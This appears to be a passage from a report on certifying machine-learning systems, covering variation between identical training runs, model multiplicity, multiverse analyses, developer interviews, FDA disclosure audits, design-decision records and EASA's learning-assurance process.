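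The stress tests used the same ImageNet photographs with severe artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in more varied settings. The table gives the mean accuracy for each set of copies, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Test images | ResNet-50 (50 copies) | BiT (30 copies) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.11) | 86.2% (0.09) |
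| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. If their scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst of the 50 would be about 11 percentage points apart. Chance can't explain this, because with 50,000 test images it would add only about 0.2 points to the standard deviation. BiT was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on damaged images, but its copies still varied about 20 times as much on images with altered contrast as on ordinary ones. Changing the brightness hardly affected the variation for either network, so the effect depends on how the images are altered.

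A copy's ordinary score did not predict how well it handled one type of image damage, and neither did its score on another type. But with 50 copies, the experiment could easily have missed a correlation of 0.2.

The medical experiment used a network, designed for real-world use, that detects diabetic retinopathy (eye damage caused by diabetes) in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies that differed only in their random starting weights at fine-tuning. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the stress test used a fifth. They measured the AUC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a healthy one.

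The copies' AUC varied more on the new camera than on the ordinary test set. Some extra variation was expected because the new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test set, but the difference remained significant in a statistical test that accounted for this (p = 0.007). Two copies whose predicted probabilities were almost equally reliable on the four familiar cameras differed clearly in reliability on the new one, so a clinic that bought the new camera could not have used the original test to tell whether it had the more reliable kind of copy.

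A similar experiment with ten skin-disease networks gave weaker evidence. Accuracy varied more than expected by chance for only one of the four skin types tested (p = 0.03), and one such result in four tests could easily be luck.

Underspecification also occurs in models other than neural networks, and it can arise from choices other than the random seed. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from a person's genes. Many genetic variants nearly duplicate each other, so developers usually keep one from each cluster. The models differed only in which variants they kept. They all performed similarly on British participants in a large health study, but their performance varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between performance on the two groups was only 0.135. The model using variants chosen by a standard tool did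 no better on the second group than models using randomly chosen variants.

### Variance between identical training runs

In the same year, Pham, Qian and colleagues, in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, trained six image networks 16 times in each of many settings. The accuracy of LeNet5, a small network, ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%, but four of those runs had failed and any developer would have discarded them. Excluding such failures, the largest accuracy gap for any network was 10.8 percentage points.

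Pham and colleagues then fixed all the random seeds and kept the data, software and hardware the same, but the results still varied. Sixteen training runs of a larger network produced accuracies from 77.3% to 80.2%. A graphics processor adds numbers in whatever order its parallel threads finish, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. The software also times several versions of each operation and keeps the fastest, which may differ between runs.

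Accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, the largest gap for any class. This gap probably exaggerates the effect, because the test may have included very few camels. The two percentages match 8 and 19 correct answers out of 21.

Of 901 researchers and practitioners surveyed, 83.8% were unaware or unsure that training could vary even with all seeds fixed. A developer who records only the seed may therefore be unable to rebuild the model later. Stricter settings can solve this problem. In *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, Coakley and Gundersen (2026) checked that the same seed gave the same result on different machines in their cluster for one pass through the training data.

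Much of the variation in ordinary test scores is noise. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained 60,000 copies of a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Their accuracies spanned 1.4 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Jordan then split the test set in half. The quarter of the copies that did best on one half were on average only 0.02 points more accurate than the rest on the other half. Jordan estimated that the copies' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. Picking the copy with the best test score would therefore barely improve true accuracy, but it would inflate the reported score, as in the earlier calculation for the best of 20 detectors.

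Jordan also derived a formula for this noise in problems with two classes. If the copies' votes are well calibrated, meaning that about 30% of the images that 30% of the copies call "pedestrian" do show one, the variance in test error between equally good copies is about

*e* / (2*n*)

where *e* is the average error and *n* the number of test cases. With an error of 5% and 1,000 cases, scores would vary with a standard deviation of 0.5 points even if no copy was really better than another.

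Repeated training runs differed more on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 copies of another network on ImageNet and estimated that their true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. This agrees with D'Amour and colleagues' finding that identical training runs tend to produce models that are equally good on familiar data but not on unfamiliar data. Models were sometimes unequally good on familiar data too, for example when Jordan had trained the networks too briefly.

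Recent work mostly fits this pattern. *Order Matters* (2026) tested object detectors, which are closer to a pedestrian detector than image classifiers are. It reports standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 points of average precision, the usual score for detectors, in four settings on ordinary test images. However, each detector was trained only three times, so the study would probably have missed a rare bad run.

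Coakley and Gundersen ran each of 186 experiments 100 times to look for unusually bad runs. Forecasting models, such as those for traffic or weather, produced nearly three times as many of these as image classifiers. Larger models did not consistently vary less between runs, and the smaller model varied less in 111 of 138 comparisons between forecasting models. Among image classifiers, a network's average accuracy did not predict how much its results varied between runs.

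Other measures can vary far more than accuracy. One is certified local robustness, the share of inputs for which a proof shows that small changes can't alter a network's answer. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) found a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points across ten seeds, and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst. It compares this with a standard deviation of 0.1 points in an earlier result for ImageNet accuracy. The tasks differ, but the spread across seeds shows that a proof about one network may not hold for another from the same pipeline.

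### Medical replications from 2026

Several medical imaging papers from 2026 repeated training with different seeds and tested the models on data from elsewhere. *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* is close to a replication of the retinal experiment. It measures how well four copies of a network agree with the reference grades, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The copies averaged 0.882 on the dataset used for training, with a standard deviation of 0.009. They averaged 0.410 on another dataset, with scores from 0.327 to 0.455.

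The second dataset contained 457 cases serious enough to need referral. The best of the four copies found 160 of them (35%), and the worst found about 73 (16%). The paper's main results came from the copy that did best on this dataset. All four copies did badly, so a mismatch between the datasets was the larger problem, but the number of cases found still varied more than twofold with the seed.

*Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* tested five copies of a network that outlines growths in images of the bowel. The score for overlap with the true outline had a standard deviation of 0.005 to 0.006 on familiar datasets and 0.014 to 0.020 on two others. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining brain tumours in scans from Africa. Changing the random seed made as much difference as changing the system for outlines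 of the tumour's core, but the seed mattered much less than the system for the whole tumour.

These papers each used only a few seeds, and none was a trial in patients. But they cover different organs and kinds of model, and in each one, testing on at least one unfamiliar dataset revealed differences between copies that matter to a developer.

### Large pretrained models

Most developers who use a large pretrained model don't repeat the pretraining, so they inherit choices they didn't make. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times. The 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5% at deciding whom a pronoun refers to, but they differed widely in how closely their answers followed gender stereotypes about jobs. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

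van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found more stability. They studied 50 pretraining runs, ten for each of five model sizes, and the accuracy of the final models was mostly consistent within each size. Only two runs stood out, both among the ten largest models, and both had sudden jumps in the training loss. The largest models had 410 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The biggest models in any repeated-pretraining set they list had 7 billion.

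The effects of a choice made during pretraining can also stay hidden until somebody updates the model. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six versions of a language model with about a billion parameters, varying only the last 500 million tokens (pieces of text) of pretraining, about 1% of the total. After identical fine-tuning, the versions scored within about a point of each other on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general ability.

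Lu and colleagues then gave all the versions the same further training, on pairs of answers in which one was marked as better. The refusal rate fell by 32.2 points in the version that had last seen ordinary web text and by 24.0 points in the one that had last seen text about safety. On one set of harmful requests, the drops were 51.9 and 35.7 points. The result held for a second family of models, but the difference nearly disappeared when the final text was a much smaller share of pretraining, so the result may not apply to models with far longer training. If it does, two models that pass the same approval tests could respond differently to the same update.

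Seeds sometimes matter less than choices about data. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained image generators with and without unsafe pictures in the training data, using five seeds for each. When 1.21% of the training pictures were unsafe, about 22% of the outputs were unsafe, and the training seed explained 6% of the variance. When none were, about 18% of the outputs were unsafe, and the seed explained 55% of the variance. The difference in unsafe outputs between the two datasets was still larger than the uncertainty from seeds.

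### Equal accuracy, different answers

Models can also make different predictions for individual cases in ordinary data, which researchers call model multiplicity. Two detectors that each miss 100 of 10,000 pedestrians may miss the same 100 people, or 200 different people between them. Both detectors meet a requirement to find 99% of pedestrians either way. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) gives the example of two language models that are each right 60% of the time but overlap on only 20% of their predictions. If the overlap means correct answers, 20% is the smallest possible at that accuracy.

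Measured disagreement is less extreme but still substantial. On average, two of D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 copies gave different answers for 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, although their accuracies were almost identical. On ObjectNet, they disagreed on 51% of images. For BiT, the figures were 6% and 25%, so the better model was also more consistent.

Van der Wal and colleagues compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Kappa settled at about 0.5. If chance agreement is 25%, two models with this kappa gave the same answer to about 63% of the questions. These models were weak and made many mistakes. Stronger models could disagree on fewer questions because they would answer more of them correctly.

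*Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) notes that in 2020 Marx and colleagues proposed two measures of multiplicity, ambiguity and discrepancy. Ambiguity is the share of cases whose answer would change under at least one other model of nearly equal accuracy. Discrepancy is the largest share that would change if developers replaced their model with a single such alternative. Discrepancy is probably more useful to a safety assessor, because it limits how many answers a replacement could change. Neither measure shows whether the changed answers are dangerous. If a replacement model missed 50 distant pedestrians that the original detected, but detected 50 nearby ones that the original missed, accuracy would stay the same and the car would be safer.

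### Running every combination of choices

Random seeds are easy to vary, but developers also make deliberate choices. In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the plausible options for each choice and train a model for every combination. *One Model Many Scores* (Simson, Pfisterer and Kern, 2023) brought this method from psychology to the study of fairness in machine learning. Its models predicted which low-income people in the United States had public health insurance.

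The experiment varied nine choices: which personal details to leave out, which racial groups to drop from the training data, whether to rescale numbers, how to group ages, how to group incomes, how to encode categories, which type of model to use, how to split the data for training and testing, and where to set the decision threshold. Each choice had two to five options, giving 61,440 combinations.

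Accuracy ranged from 41.9% to 72.2%. Unfairness, measured as the largest difference in error rates between racial groups, covered its whole possible range, from 0 (equal treatment) to 1. Accuracy and unfairness were only weakly correlated (0.19), so a team could have made its model much fairer without losing accuracy.

How the data was split explained 37.5% of the variation in unfairness, the threshold 8.1%, and their interaction another 31.3%. Few specifications would mention how to split the data, and Simson and colleagues were surprised that it mattered so much. It may have mattered because the smallest racial group made up only about 0.01% of the data, so moving a few people in or out of the test set could change that group's error rate from 0 to 1. The full range of 0 to 1 therefore overstates how differently the models would treat most people. Some of the options were also bad practice,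 including dropping racial groups, which Simson and colleagues advise against.

They then evaluated each model in 28 different ways without changing the model itself. For 94.5% of the models, the unfairness score changed by at least 0.9. As with the pedestrian detector's labelling rule, but on a larger scale, someone who can choose how a model is evaluated can often determine the result.

Training tens of thousands of models is impractical for a large network, but a sample may be enough. Simson and colleagues could identify the most important choices almost perfectly from a random 1% of the combinations, or about 600 models. Making sure the list of choices is complete is harder, but AI agents can help. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents from two companies analysed the same data and identified the same set of choices, though they picked the options in different proportions. Their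 typical results agreed wherever the task defined precisely what to measure. The paper recommends pooling suggestions from several models.

Someone also has to decide which combinations are acceptable. Zhan, Yu and Jia (2026), in *Position*, audited ways of processing recordings of brain activity and found that only about four in a million met a test for stability across datasets. They note that multiverse analyses show how much a result depends on the choices made but rarely lead to shared rules about which choices to allow. For a safety-critical product, a standard or a regulator would have to supply those rules.

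### From benchmarks to certified products

Few of these experiments used a certified product, and they measured wrong answers rather than injuries. A car that needs detections in five consecutive frames before it reacts will be unaffected by many single-frame errors, but it may still fail if a hidden weakness causes its network to miss the same person in every frame. How much a given spread in accuracy affects the accident rate therefore depends on the rest of the system, and benchmark scores alone aren't enough to determine it.

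Real developers also do more than these pipelines did. A competent team would notice that a detector fails on pixelated images and add some to its training data. That would probably reduce the spread for pixelation, though perhaps not for conditions nobody had thought of.

In other respects, the experiments probably understate how much the requirement leaves open. Changing a seed explores only a small part of *F*\*, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) found that different starting weights don't always produce very different models, so they added a penalty that forces models to rely on different features of the image. Their models gave the same answers to most questions about pictures while using different visual clues. None of the image experiments varied the labelling rules or had separate teams build a detector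 from the same written requirement, which would test more directly how much it leaves open.

### How a certifier could use the results

The most direct use is to turn stress tests into requirements. The pedestrian detector might have to find 97% of pedestrians when there is rain on the lens, or give the same answer when only the colour of a coat changes. Each requirement removes some candidates from *F*\*. If half of the equally accurate candidates passed each test, and the results were independent, only about 3% would pass all of five tests. The team would need to train about 30 candidates to expect one success. It would be more sensible to improve the pipeline so that most candidates pass.

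Some extra information of this kind is unavoidable because, as Teney and colleagues show, performance on familiar data can't identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data without further assumptions. Developers can also build such assumptions into training. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies this approach for prostate cancer, using clinicians' knowledge to constrain a model. But a stress test covers only the condition its designers thought to include. Scores on one type of image damage hardly predicted scores on another, so a certifier shouldn't assume that a detector that handles blur will also handle snow.

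Certifiers could also ask developers to report how much results vary across repeated training runs, because one run may be unrepresentative. *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy* (2026), on detecting a parasite, gives an AUC of 0.961 as its main result, but discloses that this was the best of five seeds and that the average, 0.934, is the performance to expect. *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* reports a single run with unrecorded seeds and acknowledges that its small improvement in outlining tumours could be due to the seed. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) calculates that claiming one medical imaging model is better than another requires more evidence once such variation is taken into account.

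Variation between copies from the same pipeline matters much more when the developer retrains than when the model is frozen, because a certifier can test the frozen copy that will go into the product. If the copies vary little on a stress test, there is a better case for giving a retrained model a shorter check instead of a complete retest.

Finding rare bad runs takes many repetitions. If one run in 20 is bad, three runs will all look fine 86% of the time, and ten runs will 60% of the time. A developer would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. That many runs is practical for a small network but not for a large pretrained model, though developers could at least repeat the fine-tuning.

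Finally, a developer could train several equally accurate models and release the safest. Jordan's results suggest that comparing them on familiar data is pointless, but that comparing them on stress tests can work because the models really differ there. The developer would then need fresh stress-test data to evaluate the chosen model, because selection inflates its score. The gain may also be modest. Choosing the best of ten ResNet-50 copies would raise accuracy on pixelated images from 19.7% to about 23%, whereas BiT, with its larger network and far more training data, averaged 55.5%.

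## Interviews and document audits: how decisions are made and recorded

Simson and colleagues could list the nine choices behind their 61,440 models because they built the experiment around those choices. A certifier who wants a similar list for a real product depends on what its developers remember or wrote down. Researchers have studied how good this information is likely to be by interviewing developers and counting the omissions in public documents about finished products.

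### When developers fix the requirements

Nahar, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*, interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies. All the interviewees worked on products with a learned component that were in use or intended for use. In 13 organisations, the team built a model first and a product around it later, so the model's abilities shaped the product's requirements. In another 13, developers added a model to an existing product and derived the model's requirements from that product. The remaining two developed the model and the product in parallel.

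Even teams that started from the product did not always have clear requirements for the model. Most organisations gathered requirements informally and documented them poorly, and modelling teams rarely received requirements beyond accuracy, security and privacy. Some requirements were impossible to meet. One project manager wanted to promise that a model would produce no false positives, which the data scientist knew would not work. Nineteen participants said the uncertainty of machine learning made timelines hard to estimate, and a few said their teams had released inferior models because time ran out.

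Privacy law can make it difficult to decide late in development which data a model needs. Vogelsang and Borg (2019), in *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning*, interviewed four data scientists for about an hour each, two in research and two in industry. The one who worked on cars explained that developers are expected under European law to know which personal data a model needs before they build it. He might expect to need 20 of 100 items but could not say which 20. He therefore had to ask for consent to use all 100, and the legal department later told him that collecting the 80 unused items was illegal.

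Requirements can also go out of date. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026), Saeeda and Abraham interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers in spring 2025 who worked on perception for vehicles. The paper reports that developers retrain models and change sensors faster than they update the written requirements, such as accuracy thresholds and how far ahead the system must predict other road users' movements. It calls this backlog "requirements debt". If the requirements aren't updated, a certifier may check the current model against a description of an earlier one.

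This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The quotations mostly describe fast-changing technology, such as better sensors, safety tests that differ between countries and, in one case, quantum computing. Hardly any describe a document that somebody failed to update. The researchers seem to have largely inferred that changing technology leads to outdated documents.

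### Who chooses the data and the labelling rules

According to Vogelsang and Borg, data scientists make most of the decisions about selecting data, defining the score that training optimises and checking quality. This claim rests on only four interviews, but it is consistent with the international survey *Status Quo and Problems of Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (2023), which found that project leaders and data scientists do most of the requirements work. Vogelsang and Borg worry that a data scientist may choose an option because it improves the model, without understanding what it means in the field where the model will be used.

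Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023) conducted the interviews most relevant to safety, reported in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*. They spoke with ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Most of the interviewees worked at five companies that build safety-critical systems with machine learning, and they included a functional safety manager and a requirements engineer as well as model developers.

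Four of the ten interviewees described a lack of guidelines for selecting training data, partly because selection followed "grown habits" that nobody had properly documented. Six said they had no requirements for how varied the data should be, or no criteria for when the data were complete. For example, a requirement that images contain a road doesn't specify what kind of road. One developer's team had agreed to collect data in varying weather, and he wondered what that meant. Another asked how much of the data should show darkness, rain or snow.

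These teams were far from having data requirements that a reviewer could check, such as a minimum number of pedestrians at dusk in the rain. Heyn and colleagues also list as a difficulty that the design domain can depend on the available data. A certifier would instead expect developers to state first where the system must work and then collect data to match.

The data scientist from the car industry told Vogelsang and Borg that you could try to specify requirements for data, "but it won't help", because developers have to make the most of whatever data exist. That may be true of records a company already holds, but it is less convincing for a carmaker that sends out its own cameras and can decide to film at night.

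Labelling rules are often even less formal. In six of the organisations that Nahar and colleagues studied, the modelling team hired an outside firm to collect or label data. These teams often explained what they wanted verbally, without clear documentation. One participant had seen labelling companies disagree widely when given the same specification, because it was unclear. The choice of labelling company had therefore become a design decision, probably unintentionally. A developer could cheaply test a specification by sending the same few hundred images to two companies before paying for millions of labels.

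*A Data Annotation Requirements Representation and Specification (DARS)* (2025) proposes treating labelling rules as requirements. It argues that data requirements usually cover properties such as size, balance and completeness but overlook the labels. It provides a card for negotiating the rules and a template for specifying them for each scenario.

### Measures and thresholds

Somebody also has to choose the measure of success, and customers often can't judge that choice. Vogelsang and Borg's interviewees gave the example of a program that looks for errors in a dataset. If 10% of the entries are wrong, a program that never reports an error is 90% accurate, but it would score zero if success were measured by the share of errors found. A useless program could therefore meet a requirement for "90% accuracy", and the customer might not notice.

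Thresholds cause similar trouble for runtime monitors, which check a model's output during use and raise an alarm when it looks unreliable. Five of the ten people Heyn and colleagues interviewed had difficulty defining the measures for such a monitor. One asked what confidence score would be enough to count a classification as correct, and the researchers found that the relation between confidence and correct behaviour was unclear. Companies often rely on a monitor because they can't show that the model itself is safe, which one interviewee considered a mistake. Using a monitor also doesn't avoid the late decision, because the monitor needs its own threshold. If that threshold is too strict, the monitor rejects correct detections, as another interviewee reported.

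Some thresholds depend on judgment rather than a fixed number. A machine learning engineer told Saeeda and Abraham that the main requirement was that any loss of performance be justified by a more important improvement elsewhere. This is sensible for a series of releases, since almost every retrained model gets some cases wrong that its predecessor got right. But someone has to decide at each release which improvements outweigh which losses. A certifier would need a record of each of these trade-offs, which the requirement itself would not provide.

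### What developers write down

Interactive notebooks, which are files that combine code, results and comments, were the most common format for documenting requirements in the 2023 survey. They suit exploratory work and show which code ran and what it produced. But they include the reasons for a decision only if the author writes them down, and rerunning a step normally replaces its earlier result.

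Nahar and colleagues report that existing documentation was almost never enough for modelling teams to understand their data, so team members kept track of undocumented details in their heads. One team member worked with data that could have 4,000 or even 10,000 features and had given up tracking them all. Vogelsang and Borg interviewed a data scientist who said that colleagues tinker together a complex series of data-preparation steps, and that this is fine until something stops working.

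Staffing partly explains gaps in documentation. In *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023), one participant's organisation had one software developer for every four machine learning scientists, so the developers had little time to help with documentation. The paper recommends documents for the whole system, each subsystem and each component, with an owner who approves them and a record of every change. Safety standards already set similar expectations for conventional software.

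One interviewee's experience suggests that regulation can change these habits. The data scientist who worked in finance told Vogelsang and Borg that his team had to follow a predefined development process for the authorities to accept its models, and had to use at least five years of data to predict loan losses. The five-year rule settled the minimum time span before the project began, but not which loans to include.

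### How much the interviews can show

These studies are better at showing that a problem exists than at showing how common it is. In Nahar and colleagues' study, 13 of the 28 organisations were model-first. Even if the sample had been random, that count would be compatible with a true share of about 30% to 64%. It was not random, because the researchers found participants through personal networks, events and LinkedIn, and deliberately recruited most of them from outside the largest technology companies.

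The questions also encouraged interviewees to report problems. Heyn and colleagues asked about challenges, and Saeeda and Abraham asked about changing requirements and their consequences, so a team with a well-kept labelling guide had less reason to mention it. Both studies come from researchers in Gothenburg, and the later one describes the Swedish car industry, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between studies from different countries would be.

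More fundamentally, the researchers did not systematically compare interviewees' descriptions of their records with the companies' files. A developer who says that nobody documented a choice may not know that a colleague did. Another may sincerely describe a procedure that people stopped following a year ago.

### What public documents leave out

Audits avoid the problem of self-report because anyone can check the documents. When the FDA authorises a medical device, it normally publishes a summary of the evidence. For *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lin, Jain and colleagues read the summaries for 691 devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023.

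A smaller European audit, *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, covers 14 AI products for radiology and includes more questions about how developers built them. It draws on scientific papers and manufacturers' websites as well as official sources. The table combines results from both audits.

| Item | Documents examined | Share without the information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Study design | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 46.7% |
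| Sample size | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 53.3% |
| Whether the study data were retrospective or prospective | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 55.9% |
| Sensitivity (share of true cases found) | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 76.0% |
| Number of sites | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 81.6% |
| Performance by sex, age or other subgroup | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 91.3% |
| Demographics of the people studied | FDA summaries, 691 devices | 95.5% |
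| Summary of the method | Public documents, 14 products | 7 of 14 |
| Where the training data came from | Public documents, 14 products | 9 of 14 |
| When the training data were collected | Public documents, 14 products | 11 of 14 |
| How people labelled the data | Public documents, 14 products | 11 of 14 |
| Instruments used to collect the data | Public documents, 14 products | 12 of 14 |

The makers of the 14 European products disclosed what their software does far more often than the choices that shaped it. All 14 products had a public description of their inputs and outputs, but 11 had no published labelling procedure. A hospital that buys one of those 11 can't tell whether the people who labelled the images would have agreed with its own radiologists.

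The FDA summaries also give little information about how strong the evidence is. Among those that reported a sample size, the median was 300 and the range was 5 to 374,160. The other 368 summaries didn't report one, so readers can't tell whether the sample was small or large.

In the newest audit, *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough*, Salih, Díaz and colleagues (2026) screened 1,105 FDA summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles of trustworthy AI. One was traceability, which they defined more broadly than safety engineers do, to include the origin of data and models, quality control, logging and continuous evaluation. They found evidence of it in 43 of the 519 summaries they analysed (8.3%).

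That percentage is generous because it leaves out 586 summaries that Salih and colleagues excluded for containing no relevant evidence. Including them lowers the share with evidence of traceability to 3.9% and raises the share with no evidence on any of the six principles from 24.7% to about 65%. The 43 summaries with evidence of traceability mostly referred to technical records, version control or a traceability matrix. Such a reference shows that a manufacturer claims to have a record, but not what the record contains.

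Disclosure has not clearly improved. Salih and colleagues found no significant link between a device's year of clearance and whether its summary covered at least three principles. Lin and colleagues found that summaries of devices cleared from 2021 onwards reported performance by subgroup more often than older summaries did (19.3% against 2.5%), but reported the results of a safety assessment less often (13.4% against 36.8%).

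Evidence from patients is rarer still. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* covers every AI device that the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025. The researchers followed links on the agency's summary pages to find trials and used automated searches to find published results, so they may have missed some. One of them told AuntMinnie, in *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, that they had expected little evidence, but not as little as three devices.

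### Undisclosed or unrecorded

An item missing from a public summary may still be in the manufacturer's files, and the FDA may have read it. The agency publishes only what it is allowed to release. Carey reports in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that when the FDA added 211 devices to its public list, it left out most of the information in their applications. Salih and colleagues likewise warn that missing evidence doesn't prove that a device fails to comply.

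The European results support this caution. Products without a scientific publication had the lowest transparency scores, and publishing a paper has little to do with how well a company keeps its internal records. An audit of public documents therefore measures disclosure. It supports a complaint by doctors or patients that they can't assess a device, but not a claim that its developers didn't document their choices.

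Comparing full applications with their public summaries would help separate the two. According to *FDA AI Search* (2026), the full application, with trade secrets removed, is public for about 1% of the 1,247 AI devices the FDA had listed by July 2025. These dozen or so devices may not be typical, but they are enough for a first comparison. An application contains only what the manufacturer chose or had to submit, so a reason missing from it could still be in an engineer's notes.

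The interviews are better evidence that some choices were never recorded. When a team selects data by undocumented habit or gives labelling instructions verbally, the manufacturer has no record to disclose. But the interviews covered other companies, mostly in other industries, so it would be wrong to combine the two results and conclude, for instance, that 11 of 14 radiology companies have no written labelling procedure.

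Records can also exist at a supplier that doesn't share them. A test engineer told Heyn and colleagues that he treated a neural network as a black box partly because the supplier would not reveal its details. The supplier may have documented every choice, but a carmaker that has to argue for the safety of the whole car can't use records it has never seen. A certifier could solve this by examining the supplier's files in confidence.

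### Recording one choice as it is made

Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, propose that developers document a model by answering eight questions while they design it. The questions concern the model's objective, training data, data representation, architecture, optimisation objective, learning algorithm, output and evaluation. For each question, developers write down what they chose and why, and revise the answers as the project changes.

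Suppose a team is training a network to read road signs and doubles its data without taking new photographs by adding a mirror image of each one. An automatic log would record a setting such as "horizontal flip: on". In Enni and Assent's method, the choice belongs under training data, where the team would answer the question "What are good examples of desired behavior?" It might write that it added mirror images because an object remains the same object when reversed.

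Enni and Assent give essentially this reason for an imaginary program that sorts photographs from social media. The reason holds for a picture of a cat but not for road signs, because mirroring turns a "keep left" arrow into a "keep right" arrow, and the team would be training its network to give the same answer to both. A reviewer who knows nothing about neural networks could spot the mistake from the written reason, but would probably overlook the setting in the log.

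The written reason also gives testers an invariant to check, namely that the network should give the same answer to each photograph and its reflection. Enni and Assent argue that writing down the expected behaviour helps developers tell a design error from a programming error. If the network confuses the two arrows, the error is in the design if the team designed the network to ignore mirroring, but in the code if the team had ruled out mirroring and the software applied it anyway.

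The questions don't cover who made a choice, when they made it, which options the team rejected or how many models it tried, all of which a certifier would want to know. Without the number of models, a reviewer can't correct a test score for selection. These items would be easy to add, and software could fill in most of them.

There is little evidence that anyone uses such records. Enni and Assent illustrated their method with the imaginary program and did not test it with developers. Eight of Nahar and colleagues' participants said that more formal requirements documents helped people understand each other. That is encouraging, but it is an opinion about a different kind of document. None of these studies measured whether assessors find more faults when they have a record of design choices. A researcher could test this by planting a mistake like the mirrored road signs in several projects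 and giving only half of the assessors the written reasons for the design choices.

### Reasons written after the fact

A sceptic would reply that developers can fill in every box and still leave the real reasons unknown. Enni and Assent modelled their imaginary program on AlexNet, a well-known image network built by others, and state openly that they made up the reasons for its design, yet the result reads like a genuine record. A developer preparing for an audit could similarly make up reasons for settings that came from trial and error or from an old project.

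An invented reason for a design decision is harder to expose for a neural network than for conventional software, because nobody can check it against the weights. Even if the law required developers to record their reasons, they could still record false ones.

A sincere reason can also be mistaken. Many developers expected image networks to recognise objects by combining simple patterns into increasingly complex shapes, but Enni and Assent cite later experiments in which networks trained on ImageNet relied heavily on texture. A team that had documented the common expectation would have had a complete and honest record that was wrong about its own model. Still, the expectation was specific enough for an experiment to contradict it, whereas a setting recorded without a reason provides no explanation to test.

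The objection is therefore a good argument against accepting a stated reason as evidence of safety, but a weaker one against asking for reasons. Certifiers can make it harder to invent reasons afterwards by requiring developers to commit to a reason, and to the behaviour they expect, before they see the test results. An automatic log is more trustworthy than an explanation for facts such as the number of models tried or the date a labelling rule changed.

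Sometimes developers choose an option only because it scored best. They should be free to record that reason, because a certifier who reads it will know to ask for results on fresh data.

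## Aviation rules: assurance of the learning process

Some teams in the interview studies chose training data by undocumented habit and explained their labelling rules only verbally. Under EASA's aviation guidance, developers would have to write down how they choose data and how they label it. EASA accepts that reviewers can't trace a network's weights to requirements, so it asks developers to document the data, training and tests behind those weights instead. It calls this approach learning assurance.

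Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, compare the European and American approaches from the point of view of three manufacturers: Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace. They cite EASA's definition of learning assurance as planned actions that give adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The component must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance and perform well enough on new or slightly altered inputs.

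### From a V to a W

EASA worked out the process with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software, in a ten-month project that ended in March 2020. They used a camera-based landing guidance system as their example. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes a second project, on a system that spots other aircraft.

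The process has the shape of a W because it joins two Vs. In the first, developers turn requirements into datasets, plan and run the training, and test the trained model. In the second, they convert that model to run on the aircraft's hardware and test it again, because the conversion may have changed its behaviour. Conventional development continues for the rest of the system. EASA's diagrams have arrows leading back to earlier steps because developers repeat many of those steps.

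Cima and colleagues correct a misleading passage about the test set in the 2020 report. Developers should compare candidate models on a separate validation set and normally test only the one they select. They can test several, but only with careful control, because doing so may invalidate the guarantee, as the earlier calculation for the best of 20 detectors showed.

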